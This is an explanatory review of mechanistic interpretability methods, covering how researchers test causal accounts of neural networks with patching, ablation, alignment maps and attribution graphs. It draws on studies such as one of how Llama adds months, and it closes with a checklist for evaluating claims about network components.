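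In the original experiments, the search found perfect alignments for the shape-matching task, this time with a trained network, and for judging whether one word's meaning includes another's. In the word task, the state that seemed to stand for this relation turned out to consist of smaller states that identified the individual words, so the network could have been storing the two words instead of the relation. The states for "same or different" did not break down in this way. High accuracy for one variable is therefore a reason to test whether simpler variables explain the same result.

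### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these methods to study how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space. This suggested that the model might find the answer by moving around the circle, like the hand of a clock. Alternatively, it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February.

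The team tested the model on months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums. For steps no longer than one cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly.

They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its two inputs. For example, they patched the starting month from a question about six months after October into one about two months after April. If they had found the right directions, the answer would change from June to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the starting point or the step size was more than 95% accurate in all three cyclic tasks. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer became almost perfectly accurate. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

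This result does not show whether the combined value is 14 or February. To find out, Feucht and colleagues copied the answer state from a month question into an ordinary sum, where the clock hypothesis would predict the number 2 or perhaps a month. In more than 60% of cases, the model instead gave the full sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. Copying the state never made the model more likely to name a month. Two month questions with the same answer, March, but different sums, 3 and 15, led to different numbers.

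The patches also worked in the other direction. Copying the state from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". The success rate was at least 40% in each of the three cyclic tasks, and for months it was close to the model's normal accuracy.

Patching also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. For month questions that it answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, the patched sum was still correct in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had found the correct sum (30 in the October example) but failed to convert it into the right month.

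The model represents the months in a circle but does not appear to use the circle for the addition. Probes found the circle at the position of the month's name in the question. At the last position, where the model adds, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the circle of period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle of period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues learned these circles from ordinary sums and then used them to change the answers to month, weekday and hour questions. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests these features alone may not fully control the later layers.

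Finally, the team used ablation to find the neurons involved. They picked 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, whose outputs pointed along the directions found for the sum:

| Neurons set to zero in layer 18 | Accuracy on ordinary sums |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 24% |
| All the others | 86% |

The first ablation shows that the layer's other neurons cannot replace these 28, and the second shows that the 28 alone can provide most of the layer's contribution to this task. Most of the remaining loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons. Setting just the two odd-or-even neurons to zero shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring answers.

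The evidence is strong because patching between tasks could easily have failed, and the ablations support the same account. However, the evidence covers only one model and only forward addition. How the model turns 14 into February is still unknown.

### Attribution graphs

Feucht and colleagues started with possible algorithms and tested them. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a method that starts from the network instead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues liken such work to attempts in the 1990s to extract simple state machines from early neural networks.

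The method trains a substitute for the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given prompt and tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers then calculate how much each feature active on a single prompt contributes to the others and to the output. This produces a causal graph for that prompt, called an attribution graph.

Because the graph describes the substitute, its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. Anthropic's researchers tested them by suppressing or adding features inside the original. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then found Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as patching a 9 into the sum of three numbers, and it supports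 the claim that Texas is a real intermediate step. But each graph covers only one prompt and omits how the model determines where the attention heads copy information from.

### Comparing the mechanisms of two networks

Interventions can also show whether two networks use the same mechanism before anyone knows what that mechanism is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) do this by altering components outside a network's circuit, which is the set of parts that produce a behaviour. This should give a new version of the network that still uses the same mechanism.

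The test measures whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own altered version or to those of the other network. If the two networks share a mechanism, the two results should be equally likely, and the score is close to 1. If a network is always closer to its own altered version, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built each network to use one of six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks that used the same method had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged only 0.01.

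Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that each family uses its own circuit for this task. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between them was 0.13. However, two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models, and they could only suggest that some attention heads in these models may work in similar ways. If a small model shares its mechanism with a large one, researchers could study the small one instead.

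## Judging a causal account of a neural network

Researchers often claim that a certain part of a neural network, such as a group of neurons or a direction in a layer's activations, does a certain job. The evidence is often a score. For example, in 95% of tests, patching the part may have changed the output as a simpler model predicted. The claim covers both what the network calculates and where, and evidence for the first is not always evidence for the second. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and a simpler model under interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. The claim can also be wrong in several other ways despite a high score.

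### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check nearly every possible account of them. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. It calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this with simpler logical steps, including these two:

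```
(P or Q) and not (P and Q)
(P and not Q) or (Q and not P)
```

The accounts conflict because only the first requires the network to have an internal state for "both inputs are 1".

The team first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each possible subset of the network, and found 85 subsets that still gave every answer correctly. On average, a circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways. The team then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

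As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Selecting for simplicity did not reduce these to a single account.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so a false account has few chances to fail. This may partly explain why so many accounts were valid. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid accounts, although the number did not fall noticeably further after four gates. Many valid accounts can remain even with richer inputs. In a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

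Another reply is that uniqueness may not matter. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept more than one account of it. This is reasonable as long as the accounts agree on every case that matters. Nobody can test every input to a language model, so two accounts with equal scores may still disagree about an untested input.

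Sun and Toneva's comparison method tests only whether two networks share a mechanism, so it doesn't require choosing between accounts. They also used it to compare how GPT-2 predicts text with how it identifies parts of speech. The two were more similar when the model was predicting closing brackets or the punctuation at the end of a sentence than across its predictions in general. Such a result can narrow the search for a causal account without supplying one.

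### Alignment maps that do the calculation themselves

An alignment map is the rule that matches internal states to variables. If it can be any function, it can perform computations that the network doesn't.

Take the network that adds x, y and z, and consider a strange account of it:

```
D      = x − y
Output = D + 2y + z
```

This account gives the right sums. If D comes from the input (9, 2, 0), where it is 7, and everything else from (1, 2, 3), the account predicts 7 + 4 + 3 = 14. An unrestricted map can make the network's output match this prediction. The map recodes each internal state as a label for the input that produced it. After the swap, it translates the new combination of labels into a state from which the network outputs 14. Because the map does the subtraction, the network need not calculate D anywhere.

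Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this works for any algorithm and any network under a few assumptions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.

Their experiments included networks that could not solve the task, which the proof did not cover. They first tested small networks on comparing two pairs of items. Agreement with the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer when the maps could only rotate the activations, as earlier researchers had found, but it was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were flexible. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the map. A flexible map also reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network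 with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm had one internal variable, for whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training. The accuracy of a rotation rose roughly with the model's own and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

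The rotation found little before the model could do the task, as a method that detects what the model has learned should. This is the best experimental argument for restricting maps to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues find it appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. But in some cases the rotation scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

However, an analysis with this restriction will miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found such variables in small recurrent networks but had no known example of a causal one in a pretrained large language model. Circular representations of months or digits don't count as examples, because a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle. Researchers still disagree about whether clear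 examples exist.

Testing on new material offers some protection with any kind of map. The flexible maps scored poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the search. A lookup table has no entry for a new name, whereas a variable that really represents the order of the names should work for any names.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A linear map can mislead as well. Suppose the adding network has already finished its calculation, and also carries an unused copy of x:

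```
Unit 1 = x
Unit 2 = x + y + z
Output = Unit 2
```

Someone proposes that this layer stores x and y + z separately, and that a later layer adds them. The proposed map takes x from unit 1 and y + z from unit 2 minus unit 1, which is linear. To test it, one patches x from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3):

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 − Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| After the patch | 4 | 9 | 5 |

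The difference has to stay at 5, so changing unit 1 from 1 to 4 also raises unit 2 from 6 to 9. The output is 9, which matches the account's prediction (4 + 2 + 3), and the prediction is correct for every pair of inputs. The account is still wrong, because no later layer does any addition and deleting unit 1 would not change any answer.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of error in general. A parasite feature combines one direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that steers the output, although the network does not use the first to set the second. In the paper's thought experiment, a language model has an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A suitable map can link this neuron to the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching then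 makes it look as if the model chooses between "is" and "are" based on the subject's gender.

They also used distributed alignment search with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and found parasite features in real models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient.

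One way to check is to look for the parts of the network that read the supposed variable. In the example, the search would find none, because unit 1 has no outgoing weights. Feucht and colleagues' study of months in Llama is more convincing than patching scores alone would make it, because it also found 28 neurons that carry out the addition and showed that the model needs them.

### States that the network never produces

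A patch can also create an internal state that no input would produce. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how this could produce a false result. A simple version needs two units:

```
Unit 1 = 1 or −1, depending on the input (no later layer reads it)
Unit 2 = 0 for every input
Output = Unit 2 + contributions from elsewhere
```

Neither unit changes the output on normal inputs, because the first has no effect on it and the second, which could change it, never varies. Suppose we patch an input with the state (−1, 0) by replacing its component along the diagonal between the two units with that of (1, 0). This adds 1 to each unit and gives (0, 1). The output rises by 1 through a route that the network never uses, so the diagonal looks like the place where the network stores the difference between the inputs.

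Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a patch isn't flawed just because it moves partly along directions the output ignores. The earlier example of a sum spread over two units supports this point. The direction (0.6, 0.8) represents x + y, yet it lies at 45 degrees to (1.4, 0.2), along which the output never changes. Wu and colleagues also argued that a patch that reliably predicts and controls the output is useful whatever route it takes. That justifies using the patch as a tool, but a claim about how the network normally works needs evidence that the route is active on normal inputs.

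Later work suggests that unnatural states are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping single coordinates between natural states eventually produces unnatural ones, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. In real networks, three common methods, including distributed alignment search, all moved states away from their natural distribution.

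A result can be right even when the patched state is far from the natural ones. If the difference has no effect on later layers, it is harmless for a claim about their overall output, though it can matter for a claim about one of the steps in between. It is harmful when the patch activates a hidden route or changes behaviour that the experimenter isn't measuring. As a partial remedy, the same paper adds a penalty during the search on states that stray from the natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the patched states closer to normal without making the interventions less accurate.

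### Later parts that make up for a missing one

Ablation can also give false negatives because other parts of the network may compensate for the ablated one, an effect researchers call self-repair. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name into the answer for sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they ablated these heads, others that had contributed little took over part of the job. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed a whole attention layer from a language model, later layers compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and so might encourage backups to form.

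In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. Some of it came from rescaling rather than from a backup. A language model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before its final step, so removing one contribution makes the remaining ones count for more.

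Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to the score of the right name, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.8. The head's direct effect, measured with later parts held at their original values, is 2. Its total effect is 0.8, because later parts make up the other 1.2 when the head is ablated.

More recent work studies combinations of parts. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) cites a proof that activation patching measures interactions along with single effects, so ranking parts one by one can miss those that matter only together. Tomaszewski's own test used a network built with known backups and known partnerships (pairs of parts that achieve more together than separately). Removing parts in pairs revealed the backups well but did not reliably reveal the partnerships.

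Patching can also cause the opposite mistake, by making a few parts look sufficient. Asiaee restored groups of heads in GPT-2 on the same name task. Restoring three heads recovered 0.964 of the normal score, and restoring all 13 heads of the circuit recovered 0.972. But those three heads copy the name at the end, and their restored outputs already depend on what earlier heads computed, so the score doesn't show that three heads can do the task alone.

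### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues relied on the idea that the best place to change a fact is the part of the model that stores it. They disrupted a model's processing of a subject, such as the name of a building, then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and the team then edited facts by changing the weights of one of these MLPs.

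The edits worked, but in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly helped to predict which layers they would work in. For a given fact, the layer with the strongest tracing effect was often not the best one to edit. The layer edited predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing results did.

Tracing finds states that carry a fact towards the output, while an edit can succeed anywhere it can override the usual answer. Similarly, in the A, B, C system, raising A by 1 raises C by 2. Subtracting 2 directly from C cancels the rise, although neither of A's routes to C begins there.

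In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the full model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the behaviour comes from the edited part.

Knowing where a network looks up a fact can still help with editing it. Phillip Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that editing the parts that look up a fact worked better than editing the parts that tracing methods selected by their effect on the output. The edits held up better when the question was asked in a different format, and further training was less likely to restore the old fact. So knowing the mechanism seems to matter more for how robust an edit is than for whether it works at first.

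### Benchmarks and statistical guarantees

In 2025, Aaron Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find circuits, and a second tests how well they locate a given variable in a model. Distributed alignment search did best in the second part, while features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more interpretable units, did no better than ordinary neurons. Because the second part scores methods by agreement under interventions, a parasite feature could do well on it.

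An ordinary margin of error is not valid if researchers stop testing when the results look good. Asiaee proposes a remedy called certified interventional fidelity. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then calculates an interval that stays valid however often anyone checks the results.

This protection makes the interval wider. After 1,000 tests, the simplest 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points either way if the number of tests was fixed in advance, and 9.5 points if the researcher was free to stop at any time. A more efficient method imagines, for each possible true score, a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against that score after every test. If the score is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so the researcher can reject any score whose gambler does. This method gives far narrower intervals when results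 vary little. For the GPT-2 heads, it reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from 7 points to about half a point.

The share of values swapped in each test can change a score a great deal. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and the tests swapped each unit's value with a fixed probability:

| How the simplified version was made | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
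|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with a learned formula | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With 10% of the values swapped, 64 tests were enough to certify that the first version agrees with the network at least 90% of the time. No version came close to 90% agreement when half the values were swapped.

Researchers who test many circuits and report the best one also need to correct for the number they tested. The simplest correction divides the total error rate by the number of candidates, so with 20 candidates and a total rate of 5%, each is allowed 0.25%. A parasite feature that passes every test would still receive a strong certificate because, as Asiaee makes clear, none of this shows whether the score measures the right thing.

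### Checks for a claim about a part

Someone judging such a claim can work through these checks in order. The early ones are cheap, and the later ones support stronger conclusions.

1. **Write down the claim before testing it.** It should name the part, the variable, the range of inputs and the interventions, along with a result that would count against it. This licenses no conclusion yet, but without it almost any result can seem to fit.
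2. **Remove the part, using more than one replacement value.** If the output changes each time, it depends on the part for those inputs. If nothing changes, hold the later parts fixed and remove likely backups before concluding that the part does nothing.
3. **Patch the part on inputs that played no role in the search, including new names and wordings.** A high score with an honest margin of error licenses predictions about similar patches on similar inputs.
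4. **Run the same search on an untrained network and with a deliberately wrong algorithm.** If these score much lower, the result probably reflects something the network learned and not the flexibility of the map.
5. **Compare the patched states with natural ones.** If they are close, and the directions involved also vary on normal inputs, a dormant route is an unlikely explanation.
6. **Find the later parts that read the variable, and disable them.** If the effect of the patch disappears while unrelated abilities survive, there is good evidence that the network uses the variable in the way the account describes.
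7. **Look for a rival account with the same score, and test an input on which the two disagree.** Success licenses a preference over that rival, though others may remain.
8. **If the aim is to change the network, test the change itself.** Try it in other places too, with rephrased questions and unrelated tasks. An edit that holds up is safe to use within the range tested, even if the account that suggested it turns out to be wrong.
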